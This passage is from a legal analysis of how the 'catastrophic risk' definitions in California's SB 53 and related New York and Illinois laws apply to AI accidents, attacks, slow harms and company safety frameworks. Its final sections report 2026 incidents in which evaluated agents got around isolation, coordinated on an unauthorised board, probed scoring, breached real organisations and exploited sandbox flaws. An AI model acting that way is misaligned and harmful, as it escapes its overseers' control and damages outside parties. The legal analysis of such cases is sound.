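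The blackout would also have had to meet the original act's threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. The 90 excess deaths in New York City fall just short, but deaths elsewhere and serious injuries could bring the total to 100. The financial threshold would have been easier to meet than today's, because "rights in money or property" could more readily include lost income.

Most of this analysis would have been unnecessary under SB 1047's residual clause, which depended on the severity of the harm and not on the model's conduct or state of mind. A blackout with 90 excess deaths and at least $4 billion in costs would probably have qualified, since the bill's damage threshold for cyberattacks and crimes was $500 million.

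Another part of SB 1047 shows that its drafters had considered models that help run infrastructure. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This makes it more natural to read the residual clause as covering blackouts, though it does not prove that the drafters meant it to.

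CrowdStrike would have been a closer case under SB 1047. The outage cost far more than $500 million, but a developer could have argued that cancelled flights and idle offices were commercial losses, not the harms to "public safety and security" that the clause required. The disruption to hospitals would have been the best counterargument.

| Accident | Enacted laws | Original RAISE Act | SB 1047 as passed |
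|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout from an error that the model could not detect | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Blackout after the model disregards clear warnings | Probably not, though New York's assault law leaves room for argument | Probably, if it meets the scale threshold | Probably |
| Faulty update that passed its tests | No | Probably not | Arguable |
| Faulty update that the model released although it had failed its tests | Probably not | Possibly, as reckless damage to property | Arguable |

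None of these rows involves evading control. If the model had also locked out its operators, the enacted laws would cover the accident.

### When a person directs the attack

A disaster does not necessarily meet the definition just because someone caused it deliberately. If a hacker used a frontier model to cause a blackout, with the same 90 deaths, the event would be a cyberattack. But it would count under the second item only if the model acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

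One could argue that an attack directed by a hacker still has no meaningful oversight. "Oversight" and "supervision" often refer to keeping a system within proper limits, and a criminal who urges a model on is hardly doing that. This reading fits the purpose of a safety law, but it is hard to square with the word "intervention", which naturally includes anyone who steps in to steer the model. Law firms have not read the item this way in their summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine refers to an "unsupervised" cyberattack, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes criminal conduct "without meaningful human oversight".

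If the hacker's involvement does matter, an attack is hard to classify when the hacker approves each step without understanding it. The word "meaningful" suggests that such approval should not count as supervision, because otherwise a hacker could put an attack outside the law's scope with one click.

According to AGORA's copy, the crime clause in the original RAISE Act also covered conduct that would amount to aiding and abetting a crime, so it might have applied to a model that helped a human attacker. But the model still had to act with no meaningful human intervention, and it is unclear how that requirement would apply when a hacker was typing the requests. The enacted laws do not mention aiding and abetting.

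A lawyer could make a more creative argument from the item on evading control, which covers a model that evades the control of its developer "or" its user. Hackers often have to get a model to ignore its developer's safety rules before it will help them, and such a model has arguably evaded its developer's control even though it obeys the hacker. The obvious reply is that the hacker did the evading. That reply is strongest when the hacker has stolen the model and removed its safeguards, and weaker if the model itself found a way around the developer's monitoring to complete the task.

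The gap for human-directed attacks is smaller when a developer assesses risks in advance. If a model can carry out a large attack alone, someone may foreseeably let it do so, and that possibility can be a catastrophic risk even if most hackers would supervise the model closely. The developer would then have to study much the same capability whether or not a human directs the attack. A model is more likely to go unassessed if it makes a skilled hacker far more dangerous but cannot finish an attack alone.

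After an attack, the developer can no longer rely on what another hacker might have done. If the records show that a person supervised the model throughout, the attack would probably not be a reportable incident, even if it killed 90 people, unless it involved unauthorised access to the model's weights or a loss of control.

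## Which slow, repeated or diffuse harms fall outside?

Harms that build up through many small events mostly fall outside all three laws, even if they add up to far more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. One reason is the single-incident rule, which prevents separate incidents from being added together. It would probably exclude the losses from thousands of small frauds run by one model. The conduct list would exclude political manipulation and suicides linked to chatbots even without this rule.

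### What makes an incident single?

The acts leave "incident" undefined, and the word allows at least three readings:

- **One event:** the harm comes from something that happens at one time and place.
- **One cause:** everything that follows from the same plan, flaw or decision is one incident, however many events it includes.
- **One continuing failure:** an incident lasts as long as the model's conduct goes on without a real break, even if it moves from place to place.

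Suppose an unsupervised model hacks chemical plants and releases gas. In each row of the table, the gas seriously injures about 60 people in total, but never more than 30 at one plant on one day.

| What the model does | One event | One cause | One continuing failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks two plants 16 minutes apart, following one plan | No | Yes | Probably |
| It attacks one plant; its operators shut it down, restart it six months later without fixing the flaw, and it attacks another | No | Yes | No |
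| It keeps a leak going at one plant for three weeks, and the gas injures about three new people a day | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

On any of these readings, only the incident has to be single. The acts cover harm "arising from" it, so the deaths can occur months later and on several continents. An attacker's release of a pathogen in one airport could kill people for years and still be one incident. Otherwise, the laws would exclude pandemics, which are among the main dangers the weapons item is meant to cover.

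The one-cause reading is too broad if any shared cause is enough. All the harm a model does can be traced to the developer's decision to release it, so "single" would exclude almost nothing. A narrower version would combine only events that belong to one plan. But Wiener removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53 in September 2025, and courts usually presume that a deletion is meant to change a bill's meaning. That presumption is weaker in New York and Illinois, whose legislators adopted the shorter text without deleting anything themselves.

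The one-event reading fits cyberattacks poorly. Malicious software spreads, and it would be odd to list cyberattacks and then treat every infected computer as a separate incident. The reading based on a continuing failure probably fits the acts best, but it does not specify how long a pause must last before a second incident begins.

### How courts have counted occurrences

Insurance policies often pay up to a fixed limit for each "occurrence", so courts have repeatedly had to decide whether a run of losses is one occurrence or several. The largest such dispute followed the destruction of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Larry Silverstein's companies, which held the lease, had about $3.5 billion of insurance per occurrence, and their loss was much greater. vLex's *Sr Intern. Business Ins. v. World Trade Center* (2006) explains that they could recover up to that limit if the attacks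 were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two. The answer depended on more than thirty contracts, nearly all of them temporary because the parties were still negotiating.

The federal appeals court in New York first ruled on four of the insurers in 2003, in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (reproduced by OpenJurist). Three of them had relied on a broker's form that treated all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, regardless of the time or area involved. The court held that, under that wording, two hijacked planes that struck sixteen minutes apart as part of one coordinated plan were plainly a single occurrence.

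The fourth insurer, Travelers, used a form that did not define the word. The court found the term ambiguous and left its meaning to a jury, which could find either two crashes or "a single, continuous, planned event".

The juries then reached different answers under different contracts. The first found one occurrence for one group of insurers. On December 6, 2004, another jury found two occurrences for a different group of nine insurers, which was worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein, according to *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* (Pasich, 2005). The appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, and Claims Journal (2006) put Silverstein's total entitlement at about $4.6 billion.

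Two older cases discussed in the 2003 decision are closer to the wording of the AI laws. In *Newmont Mines*, heavy snow brought down two sections of a roof several days apart. The trial judge asked the jury whether this was "a single, continuous event or incident" or two separate incidents with no causal connection, and the jury found two. In *Arthur A. Johnson*, walls in two adjacent buildings collapsed 50 minutes apart during the same rainstorm. New York's highest court counted two accidents, partly because nothing showed that the first flood would have caused the second. If judges reasoned the same way about AI, two harms would not count as one incident just because they involved the same model.

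Product claims are even closer to the case of a chatbot with many victims. In *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), General Electric argued that many asbestos claims came from one occurrence, its failure to warn people about the insulation on its turbines. New York's highest court disagreed and treated each person's exposure as a separate occurrence. In *Nicor v. Associated Electric* (2006), a gas company's workers had spilled mercury in customers' homes. The Illinois Supreme Court likewise counted each spill separately, reasoning that losses are distinct when each results from its own intervening human act.

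These insurance cases are only a rough guide, because a court interpreting an AI law would look for what legislators intended rather than what the parties to a contract intended. They do show that an undefined word like "occurrence" can support opposite answers on the same facts, and that a one-sentence definition can prevent the dispute.

### A federal law that adds up a year of losses

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, can cover repeated small harms because it adds up losses over a year. Damaging a computer can be a felony if it causes one or more people to lose at least $5,000 in total "during any 1-year period", or if it damages ten or more protected computers in a year. A hacker who costs 50 victims $100 each within a year reaches the first threshold.

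When the federal government brings a case, the act also adds in losses from "a related course of conduct" that affects other computers. That phrase is close to the one Wiener deleted from SB 53. The act defines loss to include revenue lost when service is interrupted, but it is uncertain whether the AI laws count such revenue.

Adding up losses is easier in a criminal case, though, because a prosecutor can count them after they happen, whereas a developer would have to forecast a year of small losses among people it doesn't know.

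### Three cases

The table applies the enacted definition to a series of suicides, a mass fraud and a campaign of political manipulation. The last column shows whether the July 2025 wording, "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", would have changed the result.

| Case | Large enough? | Single incident? | On the conduct list? | Would the July wording have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
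| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in a year | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| An unsupervised model takes $1.2 billion in small frauds | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A model misleads millions of voters | No | Probably not | No | No |

### Suicides linked to a chatbot

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

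Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and the plaintiffs in the other three alleged psychological harm. Another company, Character.AI, was sued in 2024 over the death of a 14-year-old boy and agreed to settle in January 2026. None of these complaints proves that a chatbot caused a death.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company was then reporting about 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

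About 12.8 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and many of them would presumably talk to a popular chatbot about it. The figure of 1.2 million users therefore does not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. But with that many users, even a small effect could matter. If a fault in the model led to one extra death per 20,000 of them, 60 people would die.

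If researchers showed that a model had materially contributed to 60 suicides in one year, the number would exceed the casualty threshold, and the developer's own statistics would make it hard to call the risk unforeseeable. But each death would follow from a different conversation at a different time and place, and from the user's own act. The General Electric and Nicor decisions both suggest counting the deaths separately.

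A lawyer could try to link the deaths through a shared cause, such as a faulty update. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. If 60 suicides had followed from such an update, a lawyer could at least argue that they were one incident.

The conduct list would still exclude suicides linked to chatbots. California makes it a separate felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and that crime is not on the list. In New York, causing a suicide through duress or deception can be murder, but this would require showing that a person who sent the chatbot's messages would have intended the death, whereas the usual allegation is that the product was unsafe.

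The "evading control" item does not fit well either. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but that is a defect, and the narrower reading of the item does not cover defects.

The July 2025 draft would probably not have covered the suicides either. Its longer phrase might have let them count together as one course of conduct, but its item on crimes required extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony. California's statutory list of serious felonies does not name aiding a suicide. The draft also required more than 100 casualties.

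The original RAISE Act might have covered a larger series of deaths, because it had no single-incident rule. The state would still have had to show that a human in the model's place would have committed a crime involving at least gross negligence.

The enacted laws would not require a developer to report individual deaths linked to a chatbot's harmful answers, because a chatbot that gives such answers has not usually escaped anyone's control.

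### Thousands of small frauds

Suppose someone tells a frontier model to make money and leaves it running unsupervised for a year. The model pretends to be relatives, landlords and charities, and takes an average of $4,000 each from 300,000 people. The total is $1.2 billion, equal to only about 7 percent of the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024.

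The conduct in this example is on the list, because obtaining money by lying is theft by false pretense and nobody is supervising the model, unless a court decides that one instruction a year earlier counts as supervision. The $1.2 billion is plainly a loss of property. Whether the danger counts as catastrophic therefore depends almost entirely on the single-incident rule.

There are 300,000 incidents averaging $4,000 each if an incident is one event, but only one if it is one cause. The continuing-failure reading gives no clear answer, because the model never stopped working but each fraud had its own victim, lie and payment. At least in California, the better reading is probably not to add the frauds together, because legislators deleted the word "scheme" from SB 53, and most lawyers would use that word for a long-running fraud against many people.

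Since 2023, California's theft statute has expressly allowed prosecutors to add up the value taken in "distinct but related acts" and charge one count of grand theft, if the acts had one intention, one impulse and one plan. A developer could argue that California legislators know how to write a rule for adding thefts together and did not write one in SB 53. The state could argue that the model's conduct, if a human had done it, could amount to one large theft, and that one theft is one incident. The developer's argument is stronger, because the theft statute itself describes the acts as distinct.

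The same fraud could fall within the definition if it happened faster. Thousands of copies of a model working in parallel might contact all 300,000 victims in one afternoon, which would look much more like a single incident. A developer that foresaw a material risk of this fast version would have to treat it as catastrophic, and in assessing it would examine most of the abilities that the slow version needs. But banks are more likely to notice and block a billion dollars of suspicious payments in an afternoon than over a year, so the slow fraud, which the definition probably leaves out, may be the more realistic danger.

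### Political manipulation and dependence

Legislators heard about manipulation while working on SB 53. The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis describes experiments in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, and warns that users who form close bonds with flattering chatbots could become "highly susceptible" to the messages of a few powerful actors. It cites a trial by Salvi and colleagues in which 820 people took part in short online debates. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had some personal information about them had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than those who debated a human. Without the personal information, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The trial is also weak evidence about how people vote, because it tested only short debates with strangers.

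Suppose a model sends millions of voters individually tailored false messages that change the result of an election. Nobody is killed or seriously injured, and no property is lost, so the harm meets neither scale threshold. Deceiving voters is not on the conduct list. The July wording would make no difference, because it could only combine harms that the law already counted.

Manipulation would not meet the definition just because it caused enough casualties. If the false messages set off a riot that seriously injured 60 people, the riot would count as a single incident with enough victims, but inciting a riot is not on the list. The state would have to argue that the model itself committed assault through the rioters, which is difficult because each rioter decided to attack someone.

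Growing dependence on AI is even harder to fit into the definition. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that another 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some may lose friendships, skills or confidence in their own judgment, but there is no accepted way to convert those losses into a number of serious injuries. The definition also omits discrimination by AI systems in hiring or lending, although that can be measured.

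Legislators probably left such harms out of SB 53 deliberately. The committee's analysis uses three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that come from widespread reliance on AI. The findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 mention the first two but not systemic risks. The committee also observed that bias, deepfakes and job losses had already had real effects, while scientists were still debating widespread social harm from malicious actors or a loss of control. SB 53 mostly addresses the more speculative dangers, which is defensible if legislators wanted to concentrate on the most severe outcomes.

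### Could a catastrophe build up gradually?

Leaving out gradual harms is easier to defend if they are always less serious than sudden ones. Some researchers deny this.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" existential risks from "accumulative" ones. In the decisive kind, an overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms interact and weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. The paper's scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights, none of which has to be catastrophic alone. For example, people who no longer trust official information may ignore instructions during an attack on the power grid, and an economy already in trouble will recover from the attack more slowly.

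In this scenario, the state laws might cover the final shock if it was an unsupervised cyberattack. They would not require a developer to assess the years of damage that made the shock so destructive. A careful developer might still consider some of that damage, because the same attack would foreseeably cause more casualties in a weaker society.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that may never include a final shock. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems gradually take over this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people will have less power to make them respond.

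Losses in one area would also make it harder to resist losses in another. A company that earns more by replacing its staff can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would protect workers, and citizens whose work the state no longer needs have less to bargain with. In the paper's scenario, no AI system has to seize power or disobey its owner, and each step could be a lawful business decision that looks sensible at the time.

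Such a process would not meet any relevant part of the state definition. It would involve no single incident and possibly no casualties, and a model that does its job well does nothing on the conduct list.

The most obvious objection to these arguments is that a slow process leaves time to respond: voters can demand new laws, and governments can tax, restrict or redistribute the gains from AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people's ability to respond would also erode. People could still act if they noticed the problem while governments depended on their votes and labour, but they might not be able to if the benefits of each step hid the overall loss until late. Evidence from past technologies is mixed. Societies eventually regulated factories and pollution, but often after decades of harm, and never after most human labour had become unnecessary.

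Another objection is that AI systems that really served their users would warn them and help them protect their interests. This seems right, but it is less convincing where people compete, because a company may not be able to afford to follow advice to keep its expensive human staff. The disagreement is mainly about whether people could use better advice to cooperate, and neither side has much evidence yet.

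Third, the accumulative account is hard to test. Almost any social problem can be described as one more step toward collapse, and a society can have many such problems for a long time without collapsing. Kasirzadeh's argument shows that the accumulation is possible and gives reasons to study how risks interact, but it does not provide a probability that a legislator could use.

Someone who accepts the argument might still doubt that SB 53 is the right law for addressing such harms. Its duties fall on individual developers, and no developer could say how much its own model contributes to a decline in public trust when competitors, social media and politicians contribute too. Removing the single-incident rule would not solve this, because the law would still require a developer's model to "materially contribute" to a foreseeable harm.

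### Do other laws deal with these harms?

Defenders of a narrow definition usually argue that other statutes can deal with the harms it leaves out. The best example of such a statute is California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53.

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish that protocol on its website, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit images.

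SB 243 applies regardless of how many people might die, and it covers small companies as well as frontier developers. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. For an individual user in danger, SB 243 is much more useful than SB 53.

It has several limits, however:

- It does not require an operator to test a new model for this danger before releasing it, or to publish a risk assessment.
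- Operators must report to the state each year from July 2027, but on the number of crisis referrals and on their protocols. A report would not show how many users had died.
- The duties to remind users about breaks and to block explicit images apply only to users whom the operator knows to be minors. Most of the plaintiffs in the November 2025 lawsuits were adults or the families of adults.
- It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as many voice assistants and video game characters. A general-purpose product such as ChatGPT does not clearly fit an exemption, but its operator could dispute that it is a companion at all.

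New York's similar law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Illinois instead restricted the use of AI in therapy in 2025. An AI product that someone uses as a friend may not count as therapy, so residents of the three states do not have the same protection.

Mass fraud is also covered by laws older than the frontier AI laws, but these mostly punish the person who runs the scheme. They work less well when that person disappears after typing one instruction or lives in a country that will not extradite. Theft and wire-fraud statutes also do not require the company that built the model to find out in advance whether the model can defraud 300,000 people.

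Other laws help least against manipulation. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges. The federal case depended on his use of misleading caller ID, so it is little help against a chatbot that misleads people in private conversations. California tried to restrict election deepfakes more directly, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of its laws, one for violating free speech and the other for conflicting with the federal statute that protects online platforms.

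## How have companies and officials applied the definition since January 2026?

Large frontier developers have applied the definition mainly in their own frameworks, which treat the statutory numbers differently. California officials have said very little publicly about the definition. By early December 2026, there was no known penalty or lawsuit under SB 53, and the state had not yet published its first summary of incident reports. New York's and Illinois's acts were not yet in force, so only California's applied in 2026.

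### What the companies' frameworks count as severe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to repeating the statutory numbers. The company published it on May 28, 2026, as its framework under both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm", and gives figures of "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident to which a model materially contributes.

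OpenAI's figure leaves out serious injuries, so an attack with 20 deaths and 200 serious injuries would exceed California's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission may not matter much, because the framework lists its figures after the word "including". That makes them examples of severe harm, and OpenAI could still count such an attack.

The framework also replaces the conduct list with four categories of risk, most of them wider than the statute:

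- The cyber category covers help to human attackers, which the enacted definition leaves out.
- The weapons category covers accidents as well as attacks.
- Loss of control includes being unable to direct or shut down a model reliably, which is close to the wide reading of "evading control" and could cover a malfunction.
- Harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, has no counterpart in the state definition. OpenAI describes its approach to this category as exploratory.

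The stated scope of OpenAI's framework looks narrower than SB 53 requires in one respect. The framework covers released models, and it covers internal use "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and mentions circumvention only as an example. The law would cover the risk of an employee using an unreleased model to plan a chemical attack, but OpenAI's stated scope does not clearly include it.

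Elon Musk's company xAI adopted the statutory definition, including its injuries and conduct list, by reference. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, addresses malicious use and loss of control, and states that these risks include, but are not limited to, catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June 30, also refers to the company's own "significance and severity thresholds" for deciding whether to add new areas of risk.

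Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains no casualty or dollar figure, and nothing in it identifies it as Google's framework under SB 53. It distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe" and sets separate capability levels for each. When a model reaches a level associated with severe harm, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough. The lower levels require a risk assessment but no safety case.

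These terms don't establish whether an attack that kills 60 people would be severe, significant or neither. The uncertainty matters most for cyberattacks, because Google has set a lower level for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for hacking. If Google considers a $2 billion cyberattack significant but not severe, none of its cyber levels applies, even though the loss is twice California's property threshold.

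Google also allows itself to consider rivals' models, reasoning that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has weak safeguards. California's exclusion for public information does not cover this case, because another foundation model does not count as a public source. Google could therefore decide on these grounds that a release is acceptable, but it would still have to address the danger as a catastrophic risk in its framework.

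Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is for SB 53 and other legal requirements. According to Anthropic's announcement, it covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The announcement gives no casualty or dollar figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a separate, voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, which the company says may go beyond the law or differ from it.

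The separation affects how easily Anthropic can change its commitments. The company supported SB 53 partly because the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety practices. But the law requires developers to publish a justification only for material changes to the legal framework. *Published company policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists five versions of the voluntary policy, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic published the new version, but if the pledge was only in the voluntary policy, SB 53 did not require the company to explain the change.

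Meta's February 2025 framework set its risk levels by whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a particular attack, not by the number of victims. Meta and the other four companies have since updated their frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, criticises the five companies' frameworks because they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Lacking them does not by itself violate SB 53, which does not require a developer's capability thresholds to be numerical.

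### When a company's bar is higher than the law's

OpenAI also has a second document, its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, these thresholds are about 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money. OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, but still calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in its announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

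Suppose a company assessed only dangers above the higher threshold, and its model could help someone release a chemical agent in a concert hall and seriously injure 300 people. That danger would still be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, whatever the company called it. A framework that omitted it would not fully describe how the company handles catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that the company had failed to comply.

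SB 53 only partly supports what would be the company's best defence, that the act lets it choose its own thresholds. The act refers to thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", so a company can choose which capabilities to test and how, but not how many victims make a risk catastrophic.

The public might never notice the gap, however, because a transparency report covers only the assessments that the developer conducted and would omit any danger it never assessed. If the attack then took place, the developer would have to report it, because the reporting duty uses the statutory definition rather than the developer's own. It could also face legal trouble for announcing that the model posed no catastrophic risk when it meant only that the model did not reach the developer's threshold.

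A higher casualty threshold makes less difference for biological weapons, because companies test what a model can do rather than how many people an attack would kill. A model reaches the middle of OpenAI's three tiers for weapons when it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Such a model could contribute to an attack with 60 victims or 60,000, so the same test works for a lower or higher threshold.

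The difference is larger for cyberattacks. A $5 billion attack is five times California's property threshold but a small fraction of "hundreds of billions". A company that designed its tests around the higher figure might reasonably focus on attacks on a national power grid and pay less attention to an attack on one large hospital chain.

It is also unsettled whether a promise in a company's second document is legally binding. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, which could describe the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies would answer that the act requires only one framework and that they have said which document it is. Even if they are right, the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk has no exception for voluntary policies.

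### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The February 2026 dispute depended largely on OpenAI's own wording.

OpenAI had classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level under the Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

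OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report. Its tests had not found long-range autonomy, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on indirect tests.

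The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that a company should clarify an ambiguous rule before releasing a model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

Nobody in this dispute claimed that the model had hurt anyone. The casualty and damage thresholds matter only indirectly, as part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The state can enforce the company's promise under SB 53 only if it belongs to the company's protocols for that risk. The disputed safeguards probably qualify, since they are meant to stop a model from working against its developer's control. A promise to prevent a model from helping human hackers would be harder to enforce, because the definition does not list that conduct.

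OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous could bring it within the good-faith exception to the ban on misleading statements. That exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. To defend itself against a claim that it breached that duty, OpenAI would need to show that its interpretation was right, or at least that the wording did not clearly require the safeguards. If the safety report changed the rule instead of clarifying it, OpenAI may also have needed to publish a revised framework with a justification.

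The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself because only the Attorney General can enforce the act, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its silence since then does not show whether it has cleared OpenAI or is building a case.

### Testing the incidents of 2026

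In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

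On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In the third case, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

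The table applies the enacted definition to each case, along with the deception form of critical safety incident.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage? | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Single incident? | Probably | Probably one for each organisation | Probably |
| Unsupervised cyberattack? | Yes, on most readings | Probably | Depends on how the agent gained access |
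| Evading control? | Probably | Doubtful | Depends on whether the agent got around a restriction |
| Deception of the developer? | Possible | Doubtful | Only if the agent misled OpenAI |

None of the three comes near a scale threshold on the known facts. For example, to reach $1 billion, the damage from Mythos 5's package would have to average about $67 million for each of the 15 systems. Opening medical files can harm patients' privacy but is not a serious injury in any ordinary sense. Copying a file leaves the owner with the original.

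However, the definition covers future risks as well as past harm. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could hardly deny it was foreseeable that agents might leave an evaluation and attack a hospital or a bank. If there is a material risk that such an attack would exceed a threshold, the company has to assess and plan for it, even though the Hugging Face attack did not exceed one. The same is true for Anthropic and, since OpenAI's findings are public, arguably for their competitors.

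The Hugging Face attack fits the conduct list best. The agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until a week after it ended, so it is hard to argue that anyone was meaningfully supervising them. Supervising a test does not amount to supervising an attack on a company outside it, though an evaluator might point out that OpenAI had designed the test and given the agents their task. The agents also seem to have got around the isolation that OpenAI intended, so even the narrow reading of "evading control" probably covers them.

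Anthropic's case is less clear on that last point. If a setup error gave a model internet access and the model used it, the model did not evade any control. A model that mistakes a real company for a practice target also may not intend an attack. "Cyberattack" is still probably the right word, because the models did break into the organisations' systems and the item does not require a crime.

Anthropic later checked its own sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models. It found configuration problems that models had exploited, but no case in which a model had broken out and reached an unauthorised outside resource, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* by Captain Compliance, a compliance software vendor. Exploiting a fault in a sandbox is closer to evading control than using a connection that someone left open, but if nothing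 outside the sandbox was damaged, there was no harm to count towards the thresholds.

The three organisations' losses probably could not be counted together, because the breaches happened at different times and involved different models. A shared setup problem would justify combining them only if any common cause were enough.

Whether the Medicare portal incident was a cyberattack depends mainly on how the agent got in. If it bypassed a login, the incident was a cyberattack on the wider reading of the term, but not on the narrow reading, which requires damage or disruption. If the files were open to anyone with the link, it is hard to call the incident an attack. The location in Australia makes no difference under the definition.

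### Deception without deaths

The deception category of critical safety incident requires no injury or damage, so it is the most likely basis for having to report the Hugging Face attack. Whether the attack qualifies depends on what the agents did to hide their activity from OpenAI.

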